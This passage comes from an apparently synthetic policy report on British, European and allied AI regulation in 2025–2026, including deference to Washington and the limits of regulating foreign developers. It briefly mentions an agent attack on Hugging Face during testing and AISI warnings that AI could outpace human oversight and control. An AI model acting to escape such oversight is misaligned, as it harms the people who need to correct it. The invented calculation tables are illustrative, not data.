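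She was partly wrong about scrutiny, because MPs debated the bill again in late November. The debate did not settle doubts about the drafting. Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an event the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her. On 1 December the government was still promising a further amendment on whether the rules should cover its own services, so the bill had not yet become law.

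The clause is much smaller than the bill Labour had described two years earlier.

| | Frontier AI bill promised in 2024 | AI clause of October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies covered | The handful building the most powerful models | Developers whose models essential services rely on |
| When it applies | Before release | After an agent causes an incident |
| Main duty | Submit models for safety tests | Provide information, and possibly allow inspection or testing |
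| AISI | Independent body with its own legal standing | No change reported |
| Position in early December 2026 | Never introduced | Before Parliament; regulations to follow |

The new clause leaves the companies' agreements on pre-release testing voluntary. But it has one advantage over the earlier plan, because it could reach developers of any size whose products cause harm in Britain.

Neither measure would clearly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents. A duty to submit models before release might have applied too late, and a duty tied to British essential services would probably not have applied at all. In November, MPs on the business committee asked for controls on internal testing and containment, which would address the problem more directly.

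The published accounts mention no American objection to the clause. Britain tabled it a week after recovering AISI's access, which counts against the idea that ministers were too afraid of Washington to seek any new power over American developers. Fear may still have influenced their choice of a measure so close to what the United States was already asking for.

### The refusal to follow the AI Act

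In November, as relations with the EU improved, Bloomberg asked whether Britain might accept the bloc's stricter AI Act as part of a closer relationship. The government replied that it had no intention of aligning with the Act and would keep its own approach, based on public safety and economic growth. Narayan did not commit to a law on frontier models.

The same Bloomberg report, summarised by the Ukrainian outlet European Pravda, quotes an anonymous British official as saying that the United States might retaliate if the UK copied the EU. The official said Trump could stop AISI from testing models made by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

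The official's statement is the most direct evidence of fear of American retaliation in the British record. It linked a particular rule to a particular penalty while the policy was still in force. The penalty was plausible because the White House had obstructed AISI's access only weeks before. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from one unnamed official, and nobody outside government knows whether that official helped to make the policy.

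Britain's refusal to align with the EU AI Act does not fit the definition of deference, because Britain had never planned to adopt the Act. The refusal also predates the worry about AISI's access. City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* reported in May that ministers had been resisting alignment for months, mainly because Britain's looser rules seemed to have attracted investment. Some officials did worry about Washington, but over digital taxes and European procurement rules. The worry about AISI's access seems to have given ministers another reason for a policy they already preferred on economic grounds.

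The official's fear of retaliation matters more for the missing frontier AI bill. A British Act that made testing compulsory would give Trump much the same reason to retaliate as adopting the EU's rules would. Ministers have never said that this is why they will not commit to a bill.

Britain's refusal did little harm to its relations with the EU. At a summit on 20 November, the two sides agreed a package covering food trade and opportunities for young people, which the government valued at up to £17 billion a year.

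### The Liaison Committee and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. A cyberattack had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not yet identified the attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

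He then quoted a letter from AISI, whose scientists believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI had some measurements to support its concern. The length of cyber task that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February it was doubling in under five, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports.

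Burnham responded in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* with four guardrails on which he wanted international agreement. None was yet legally binding on developers in Britain.

| Guardrail | What could oblige a developer to comply, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in | No specific law |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | The new clause, once it is law and ministers have made regulations, and only for some incidents |
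| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Nothing; AISI tests by agreement |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Existing criminal law, which falls mainly on users |

The measures that took effect immediately applied to the government. Burnham announced an AI cabinet committee that he would chair, an investigation of the DWP attack and a review of every department's cyber defences. He relied on persuasion with developers. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI, and asked companies to be transparent and work with AISI. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should not need the companies' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

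Burnham's main hope is the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. He wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, though he accepted that the world could not wait until then to act. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Compact is more specific than the Paris declaration, which Britain refused to sign partly because it lacked practical clarity. But G20 leaders' agreements are political commitments that no court enforces, and because the group works by consensus, the United States could block the Compact or insist on weaker wording.

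Washington is not known to have replied to the proposal by early December. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV presented Burnham's evidence alongside a September post in which Trump claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The task force's demand for incident reports and the reversal over AISI show that the Trump administration can accept some oversight, though so far on terms it sets.

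Some American developers were more receptive. In a November essay, Amodei had proposed principles for legislation, including testing, audits and independent evaluators. On the day Burnham gave evidence, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to improve its safety.

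## Whether a mid-sized democracy can regulate developers based abroad

When Burnham asked American developers to be transparent in November 2026, no British law required them to agree. A state can still set terms for anything a foreign company wants from it, such as customers, government contracts or space in data centres. It has much less influence over what the company does at home, where it trains its models and tries them out on its own staff.

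### What each means can reach

| Means | Within reach | Out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions on market access | Release in the country, tests before it, incident reports after it | Models the company never offers there |
| Fines on worldwide turnover | Breaches of any duty already in law | Companies with nothing in the country to lose |
| Duties on local customers and data centres | Use by hospitals, banks and other businesses; computing on local soil | Models running abroad for foreign users |
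| Public purchasing | Models the government itself uses | Everyone else's use |
| Joint action with other states | The same things, across a larger market | Countries that stay out |

Market access is the strongest of these. A law can forbid a company to offer a model until testers have examined it, wherever the company is based. It can also regulate earlier conduct indirectly, for example by refusing a model whose developer had not reported incidents during training, though officials would then depend largely on the developer's own account of what had happened. A developer that finds the conditions too heavy can keep the model off the market, which would deny it to local businesses but would not stop a criminal abroad from using it against them.

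The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose AI, 3% of worldwide turnover, deters only companies that want to keep selling in Europe. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board with no British offices, £20,000 for ignoring information requests under the Online Safety Act, and 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay. The large AI developers are easier to reach, since they have British customers and staff, and Google DeepMind is based in London. The Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom ask a court to make payment companies and internet providers stop serving a site that breaks the law. Parliament could create a similar power over AI developers, but using it would cut off every British business that relied on the model.

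A country can avoid the difficulty of regulating a developer abroad by placing duties on the developer's domestic customers. Britain's October 2026 amendment does this, reaching developers through the essential services that use their models. Government plans published that August would also let ministers order essential services to stop using technology from any company they consider a national security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). The plans were aimed at suppliers linked to hostile states, and the power would be hard for ministers to use against a company from the United States, Britain's closest ally. Customers also know little about how a developer trained a model, so they cannot report or correct most of the model's faults.

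Purchasing needs less legislation, because a government department can require test results and incident reports in a contract. In Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Holmes describes a proposed scheme under which ministers could make companies submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. A department can demand less from a supplier it can't manage without, and it has few alternatives for the most capable models.

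Published weights are the hardest case because no regulator can recall the copies once a developer has put them online. A state can set conditions before publication, if the developer cares about its market, or restrict what local businesses do with the model afterwards. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes one possible future in which open-source developers gradually adopt more responsible release practices to protect their reputation and market access, and Europe shapes those practices through trade. It also describes another in which open models make serious cyberattacks much easier for people without expertise.

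Joint action would let regulators make up for each other's weaknesses. AISI has experienced testers but lacks the legal powers over developers that the EU's AI Office holds, and the Office has only a short record of testing. *Looking ahead* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out options for the two, ranging from telling each other which skills they lack to jointly funding the training of researchers. British law could allow some of this cooperation. Telecompaper reported that changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would limit the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Britain could therefore still share it with both Brussels and Washington.

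### The Brussels effect

A country might not need to regulate a foreign developer if a larger market has already done so. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies apply EU rules to their business elsewhere even when no treaty or threat obliges them to. She calls this the de facto effect. The de jure effect follows when other governments adopt similar laws, often because companies that already comply want their local competitors to face the same costs. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use "Brussels effect" loosely and distinguishes both effects from laws, such as the GDPR, that apply to foreign companies by their own terms.

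Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions:

1. The market is so large and wealthy that companies cannot easily give it up.
2. Regulators have the expertise and the power to enforce the rules, including by excluding companies that break them.
3. Politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, whereas capital can leave.
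5. Companies gain more from one standard everywhere than from taking advantage of weaker rules elsewhere.

The first four conditions let a government impose its rules on foreign companies that sell there. Only the fifth, which Bradford calls "non-divisibility", makes the rules global. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) explained that non-divisibility can have legal, technical or economic causes. For instance, two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, and making one version of a product may be cheaper than making two.

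The EU's market is large enough to matter to any developer, but Britain's, with fewer than 70 million people, matters much less. Bradford gives the EU's law on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars as an example of a failed rule. It had little effect on American manufacturers because they sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which sold many, adapted. AI developers sell more in Britain than American carmakers did in Europe, but when computing power is scarce they can sell the capacity British customers would have used to others, so they would lose less revenue by leaving.

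The EU does better on enforcement and political will than Britain, which has repeatedly postponed its own rules. The fourth condition favours rules on sales over rules on training, because a developer can train its models in Nevada but cannot move its British customers there.

The evidence on the fifth condition is mixed. A developer usually sells the same underlying model everywhere, so a test for dangerous capabilities done for Brussels is also useful in London and Washington. It also cannot protect the model's weights from theft for European customers alone. But it can easily release a model later in one country or switch off a feature there. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written in 2022 about the draft Act, argues that LinkedIn would probably have to change its algorithms worldwide because its users form one network. A company that sells software for sorting job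 applications, however, could follow the rules only in Europe, since code is easier to vary than a production line.

The Brookings article did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. Its reasoning suggests that duties to test and secure a model are likely to spread, while duties that affect how a product works in each country may not.

The evidence so far is thin. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still used the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, and that only Mistral, a French company, referred explicitly to the AI Act. Privacy policies are a poor place to look for the Act's main effects, since its safety duties concern tests and reports to regulators. But compliance was incomplete even on a simpler duty, the public summary of training data. In *Enforcement day is here!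 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AIAL, a Dublin research group, also criticised some of the published summaries as vague. Google, for example, published one document for a whole family of models trained in different ways, whereas Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries.

Bradford also assumes that other governments can do little about EU rules. In 2014 she described them as "passive spectators" with an imperfect ability to restrain the EU through sanctions. The United States has since tried to influence those rules with tariff threats in 2025 and 2026. Her conditions still help predict what a company will do when its own government stays out of the dispute.

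### What GovAI found about delayed releases

Opponents of regulation argue that strict rules would make companies withhold their best models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, examines how often this had happened. The researchers listed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 and compared when, and whether, each model became available in the United States, the EU and Britain. They then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

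| Compared with the United States | EU | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delays to the highest-ranked model of the time | One, of 71 days | None |

The last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by their results on many tests. The one delay affected the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but developers in the EU could build on the model as soon as Americans could. Most releases therefore reached Europe on time, and Britain never had to wait for the best model. Delays became rarer over the period, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

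They found 68 cases, apparently counting the EU and Britain separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. They attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main barrier, especially the question of whether companies could train models on personal data. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing support for a language.

Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the wording of the laws cannot explain the gap between 11% and 7%. GovAI attributes the gap to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, a government can avoid some delays by telling companies early what a rule requires, without weakening it.

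The GovAI study has been used to argue against new AI laws, but it supports that argument only weakly. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, which Figueiredo (2026) reported under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them, so the study cannot rule out later delays from the Act.

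GovAI acknowledges that its attribution of causes is also tentative. Companies rarely explain a delay in full, and one that is not ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator. The study has not been through formal peer review. It covers four American companies and counts a minor model the same as a major one. It does not measure how the rules benefited Europeans, such as by better protecting their personal data, or whether delays harmed them. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reported that the study showed the rules "stalling AI adoption", but the study counted releases, not how many people or businesses used the models.

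John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute that policymakers should take possible delays into account when they design AI rules. GovAI also suggested that by 2026 American national security policy might be a greater barrier to European access than regulation, citing the export controls that had just made Anthropic withdraw two models.

### A worked example

Two calculations help show when a country can regulate on its own. The numbers below are invented and are in millions of pounds a year.

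A developer compares its profit from a country with the cost of complying there and the risk that complying will encourage other governments to copy the rule. Suppose that copying would cost it £1 billion, and that complying raises the probability of copying by 20 percentage points. The expected cost of that risk is £200 million. If the rule comes from a bloc, other governments are more likely to notice it, so the increase in this example is 30 points and the expected cost is £300 million.

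| Developer's calculation (invented) | Country alone, light rule | Country alone, strict rule | Bloc, strict rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit from the market | 400 | 400 | 2,400 |
| Cost of complying | 60 | 250 | 300 |
| Expected cost of the rule spreading | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Gain from staying | 140 | −50 | 1,800 |

The developer accepts the light rule but leaves the country under the strict one because of what other governments might do next, even though it would still make £150 million there after paying to comply. In the bloc it accepts the strict rule easily, since profit is six times higher and most of the testing has to be done only once.

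Governments cannot see these figures. A developer facing the light rule might threaten to leave even though leaving would lose it £140 million, and ministers would have to guess whether it was bluffing. Real companies also have options short of leaving, such as releasing a model a few months late.

The government compares the safety it gains with the chance of retaliation multiplied by its cost. Suppose the light rule would save the country £500 million in avoided harm. For simplicity, the comparison uses the same figure for the bloc, though a bloc could adopt the strict rule and gain more.

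| Government's calculation (invented) | Alone | In a bloc that deters retaliation | In a bloc that provokes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety gained | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of retaliation | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| Cost to the country if it happens | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Expected cost | 600 | 240 | 640 |
| Net result | −100 | 260 | −140 |

Acting alone, the government does not legislate, because the expected cost exceeds the benefit by £100 million. It would legislate if it thought the chance of retaliation was below 25%, so a small change in ministers' estimate of that chance could change the decision. Joining a bloc spreads the cost of retaliation and may make it less likely, because the bloc can hit back harder. But a rule that covers a larger market also costs American companies more, which gives Washington a stronger reason to fight it, as it fought the EU's fine on Google.

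Joining a bloc therefore clearly strengthens a country's position with the developer, but it could either increase or reduce the risk of retaliation. If Britain adopted the AI Act from outside the EU, it would also have to follow rules on which it had no vote. A looser arrangement, such as accepting the same test results and reporting forms as the EU, would save developers money and let Britain keep control of its rules, but it would add less to Britain's bargaining power.

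### American state laws as a substitute

Britain could also benefit from rules made in the United States. Congress has not passed a general AI law, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell state officials about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI.

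Allies get part of this protection without passing their own laws. AISI can read the safety frameworks that companies publish for California, and a company is unlikely to test models less carefully when it sells them in Britain. California can also oversee developers' internal use of their models, which Britain cannot. Developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The US government also cannot respond to a Californian law with tariffs, as it could to a British one.

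California's SB 53 leaves large gaps in protection for people in Britain. Incident reports go to Californian officials, who keep them confidential, so a British hospital might never learn of a fault in a model it uses. The main purpose of Labour's promised bill was to make developers let outsiders test models before release, and SB 53 does not require this. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. British voters also have no say in what California requires.

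The state laws may not last. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, a sharp change from 2023, when OpenAI itself was calling for powerful models to be licensed. Congress could override the state laws, and Britain would then lose the protection it gets from them without legislating itself.

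Britain could use the US state laws while they last. Developers already prepare safety reports and incident notices for California, so a British duty to send copies to AISI would add very little work. The Trump administration might object to that as well, but it would have to explain why it is too burdensome for American companies to send AISI information they already give to California officials.

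## Whether deference is a recurring failure of democracies

Britain and the EU are too few cases to show whether democracies regularly give way to a powerful ally over dangerous technology. South Korea, Japan, Australia and Canada also depend on the United States and considered AI rules in the same years. Across the six cases, governments planned seven sets of rules, and six of these were weakened, delayed or not adopted. Only one, the EU's Code of Practice, drew a confirmed American objection. Allies gave way to Washington more clearly over taxes, encryption and online platforms, where American officials objected to specific rules.

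### Three theories of why governments give way

The idea of regulatory chill comes from research on investment treaties. More than 3,000 of these treaties let a foreign investor claim compensation from a government before a private tribunal. A tribunal cannot strike down a law, but it can award damages of hundreds of millions of dollars. Tienhaara (2017), in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, describes three ways in which this prospect can stop a government from regulating:

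- In internalization chill, officials avoid rules that might provoke a claim before they have even drafted them.
- In threat chill, a government drops or weakens a particular proposal after an investor threatens to sue.
- In cross-border chill, a claim against one country makes others wait. New Zealand delayed plain cigarette packaging while the tobacco company Philip Morris was suing Australia over the same policy, and went ahead only after Australia had won.

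Tariff threats could work in the same ways. If so, ministers would never propose some AI rules because they expect trouble, they would drop others after a specific threat, and punishing one ally would discourage the rest. American officials cite one ally's retreat when discussing others. In April 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told a congressional hearing that France had put on hold a plan to raise its digital services tax to 6%. He added, "We have tools at our disposal", according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative*.

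Research on investment claims only partly supports the theory. In *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, Berge and Berger (2019) compared 855 claims against 112 countries with those countries' environmental rules from 1990 to 2017. They found no general chill, but pending claims did slow regulation in countries with strong administrations. They had expected this because such countries have officials who vet new rules for legal risk. Their paper was a draft, so the result is provisional.

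Interviews with officials have also produced mixed results. Côté, in *Is It Chilly Out There?*, found weak support for chill. IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* describes interviews with 51 policy insiders, mainly in Ontario. Tienhaara reports that this research found ministries had changed how they make decisions. Berge and Berger found chill where administrations are strong, as they are in Britain and the EU. But Tienhaara concedes that internalization chill is extremely hard to measure, because researchers would have to know which rules a government would otherwise have made. The same difficulty affects any explanation of the missing British bill.

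Farrell and Newman (2019) look instead at the networks that carry money, information and goods around the world. These networks tend to depend on a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can gather information through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman call this "weaponized interdependence", which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The state also needs suitable institutions at home. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could shut others out of the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States could also gather information from the internet, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting a country off from it.

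The theory predicts that Washington will have the most leverage over AI rules where American companies are the hubs and American law can control them. Chips meet both conditions, and the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models suggests that models do too. The voluntary scheme that gives American officials early access to new models resembles the panopticon effect. The theory explains the Huawei ban well, but most American pressure on digital rules has come through tariffs, which rely on the size of the American market and don't require control over a network.

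Other scholars, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expect dependence to run in both directions, which would discourage coercion. South Korea is a test of that expectation because Samsung and SK Hynix dominate the market for memory chips, but Trump still threatened the country with higher tariffs.

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) compares a national leader to someone playing at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with parties, ministries and interest groups at home. The leader's "win-set" is the range of international agreements that the domestic players would accept. A large win-set makes agreement easier, but it also makes it easier for other governments to extract concessions, because the leader can't credibly say that parliament would reject them.

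Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. Germany promised to spend more, Japan to grow faster and the United States to free its oil prices. Each government contained a faction that already wanted the policy but could not win without foreign help. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt "let himself be pushed" into spending that he privately favoured. An official in Japan's finance ministry attributed 70% of his country's decision to foreign pressure and 30% to internal politics, while one in the trade ministry guessed half and half.

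On this theory, governments will give up AI rules when ministers or powerful industries already want to and few people at home would stop them. That fits both the British bill, which ministers could delay quietly, and Britain's digital services tax, which had organised defenders. Putnam's account also makes deference harder to test for, because a domestic reason for a retreat does not rule out foreign pressure. He argues that neither domestic reasons nor foreign pressure would have been enough alone at Bonn.

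### South Korea's AI law and its trade promises

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, developers of the largest advanced systems may have to identify, assess and reduce risks. The criteria for these systems include training with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. Foreign companies above a certain size with no office in the country may have to appoint a local representative.

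South Korea's AI law is mild by European standards. Companies may develop and release AI without prior government approval, according to The Korea Herald's *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*. Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026) reports that the fine for failing to label AI content is at most 30 million won, about $20,000. The science ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year.

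Korean companies had their own good reasons to want that delay. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) cites a survey in which 98% of 101 local AI start-ups had no system for complying. Large American companies seem comfortable with the approach. Amazon's cloud business called the law a reference case for regulation worldwide, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026).

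American officials were much less comfortable with South Korea's other digital policies. According to reports on their 2026 list of trade barriers, they complained about a bill on online platforms, limits on exporting location data, and network usage fees. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* reports another complaint, about the exclusion of American companies from procurement programmes for AI infrastructure. None of these reports mentions the AI Basic Act, and the American guide only advises exporters on how to comply with it.

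The platform rules were more vulnerable. The July 2025 trade deal did not cover digital services, according to Korea Economic Institute's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*. In August, within hours of meeting President Lee Jae Myung, Trump threatened countries that regulate digital services. In November both governments promised that American companies would face no discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital services, "including network usage fees and online platform regulations", according to USTR's *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade*. Luck and Gray write in *Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft* that a proposed competition law for platforms lost priority, because of trade tensions, to a narrower bill protecting the merchants who sell on them.

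The concession did not end the pressure. By early 2026 Trump was threatening to raise tariffs on South Korean exports to 25%, and in July his administration put a 12.5% tariff on most of the country's goods. The stated reason was that South Korea did not ban imports made with forced labour. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations* (2026) sets out the dispute.

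South Korea kept a frontier AI law that Washington had not attacked but set aside a platform law that it had attacked, though the country was equally dependent on the United States in both cases. Dependence alone therefore does not stop a mid-sized democracy from regulating frontier AI. But the AI law has hardly cost American companies anything yet, and the promise about "unnecessary barriers" could easily cover it once fines begin.

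### Japan, Australia and Canada

Japan chose weak AI rules with no visible push from Washington. In February 2024 a team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed binding duties for developers of the largest models. That December, while Biden was still president, an expert panel recommended relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. The government chose a lighter law than the team had proposed, and parliament passed it in May 2025. The law asks companies to cooperate and lets officials investigate and give guidance, but it contains no fines. Ministers also wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The case is evidence against deference, although a cabinet facing tariff talks in 2025 had no reason to toughen the bill.

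Australia's record looks more like Britain's. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, urged ministers to pause the proposal until they had reviewed gaps in existing law. The national AI plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails and promised an AI safety institute. The Korea Times (2026) reports that Greer said in April 2026 he wanted "outcomes" on digital rules from Australia, South Korea and the EU, but Australia had already dropped the guardrails by then.

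A few days before Australia published that plan, its parliament required large streaming services to spend money on Australian programmes, a policy American trade officials had long opposed. Australia therefore defied Washington on streaming but abandoned the guardrails, which Washington had apparently ignored. Putnam's theory explains this well, because film and television producers fought for the spending requirement, while no comparable industry backed the guardrails.

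Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and the government later proposed adding general-purpose ones. The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session. This was two weeks before Trump took office, so American pressure cannot explain the lapse. That pressure may have influenced the decision by Mark Carney's government not to revive the bill in the same form. In June 2025 his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation, and observed that neither the United States nor China wanted binding constraints. His remark suggests he was more worried about Canada acting alone than about it being punished.

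The law firm Lewis Silkin calls the general retreat a "Washington effect". *AI Report Card Update!* (Davé, 2026) quotes the firm's view that American caution reduced the appetite for AI laws elsewhere, most visibly in Britain. The timing fits only partly, because Japan's panel, Canada's lapsed bill and the first delays in Britain came before Trump's inauguration. The firm also offers no evidence of how the effect worked. Even if governments copied American caution to attract investment, that would not be deference.

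### The cases compared

The table applies the four questions that help to identify deference.

| Rule | Had the government committed to it? | Did Washington object to it specifically? | Did the change follow and match the objection? | Would domestic causes explain it? | Deference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British 35% cap on Huawei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but later | Partly: Washington also changed the facts |
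| Dutch licences for ASML | Yes, for the 2018 sale | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, on security grounds | Unclear: the intelligence is secret |
| EU limits on data transfers | Yes, in law | Yes | No | No retreat to explain | No: judges enforced the rule |
| European digital taxes, 2021 | Yes, in law | Yes | Partly: an end date and tax credits | No | Partly: the taxes survived |
| Canadian digital tax | Yes, in law | Yes | Yes, within two days | No | Yes: nothing else explains the timing |
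| British order to Apple | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Americans' data | Perhaps | Probably: the concession fits the complaint |
| EU fines on Apple, Meta and Google | Yes | Yes | No, though fines were well below the maximum | No retreat to explain | No: the fines went ahead |
| South Korean platform competition bill | Proposed | Yes | Yes | In part: critics at home | Probably: trade tensions changed its priority |
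| British frontier AI bill | Yes, in a manifesto | None known | Delay began first | Largely | Unproven: fear may have kept it from returning |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, under the AI Act | Yes, in a private letter | Partly | Yes | Mostly no: companies wanted the same changes |
| EU high-risk AI rules | Yes, in law | One unconfirmed report | Poorly: frontier duties kept their dates | Yes | Mostly no: standards were late |
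| South Korean AI law | Yes, in law | None known | Nothing to match | Yes, for the deferred fines | No: it took effect on time |
| Japanese AI law | Party proposal only | None known | Nothing to match | Yes | No: ministers never adopted the stricter version |
| Australian guardrails | Proposed | None known | Nothing to match | Yes | Unproven: resembles Britain |
| Canadian AI bill | Yes, before parliament | None known | Lapsed before Trump took office | Yes | No for the lapse; open for the failure to revive it |

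All the clear or probable cases of deference follow a specific American objection, which supports threat chill. The seven AI rules at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. Internalization chill would lead governments to retreat before Washington says anything, but so would lobbying and enthusiasm for growth, so the lack of objections doesn't show which explanation is right. The best evidence for internalization chill is the anonymous British official's remark about retaliation, which concerns only one of the six cases.

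The table probably exaggerates how often allies give way, because disputes become well known when Washington has pressed hard. But it also omits rules that ministers quietly dropped, which has the opposite effect.

### The argument over whether deference is a failure

The main argument for calling deference a democratic failure is that it gives people whom voters cannot remove influence over a decision. Labour told voters in 2024 that it would place binding rules on the most powerful AI companies. Voters can remove the ministers who have not done so, but they cannot vote out Trump if fear of him stopped the bill. They also cannot judge a trade-off that ministers have never admitted making. By this standard, Canada's repeal of its digital tax was more democratic than Britain's delay, because Canadian ministers publicly gave their reason.

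Deference may also harm allies by keeping them all from adopting a rule they would all welcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule is worth £500 million to each of five allies, and that the United States can do £2 billion of damage in total, shared equally among those that adopt it. An ally acting alone would lose £1.5 billion overall, so none would want to go first. Four acting together would break even, and five would gain £100 million each.

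The example assumes that the safety benefits stay in the countries that adopt the rule. If a developer runs one set of tests for all markets, an ally without the rule is protected anyway and might prefer to let the others take the risk, which would make cooperation even harder. But South Korea was among the first to act, and Washington did not punish it for its AI law, so allies may overestimate the danger of going first, at least with mild rules.

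Defenders of deference reply that choosing an alliance is a democratic decision. Voters want jobs, defence and access to new technology as well as safe AI, and they elect governments to balance these aims. Berge and Berger similarly suggest that, with investment claims, some regulatory chill may be sound risk management by states that face uncertain costs. This is a strong argument for letting ministers give way, but it does not justify hiding the reason, because voters who hear only that a consultation is coming cannot approve or reject the decision to defer.

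Another objection is that a national rule may protect nobody without American cooperation. This objection is strongest against rules on training and internal testing, and weakest against conditions for selling a model in the country. Britain might still protect its public better by forgoing a law to keep AISI's access to models than by passing one that ended that access. This trade-off looked worse after September 2026, when Washington interrupted AISI's access even though Britain had passed no such law.

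Critics of the idea that deference is a democratic failure also point out that autocracies defer to the United States. The United Arab Emirates, which has no competitive national elections, chose American AI over Chinese, as Just Security notes. In 2023 and 2024 its leading AI company, G42, moved away from Chinese suppliers under American pressure, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 gave up suppliers rather than a safety rule, so the case is only loosely comparable to the UK and EU delays. But it suggests that undemocratic governments are no better at resisting American pressure when they need American chips.

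### Democracy, dependence or size

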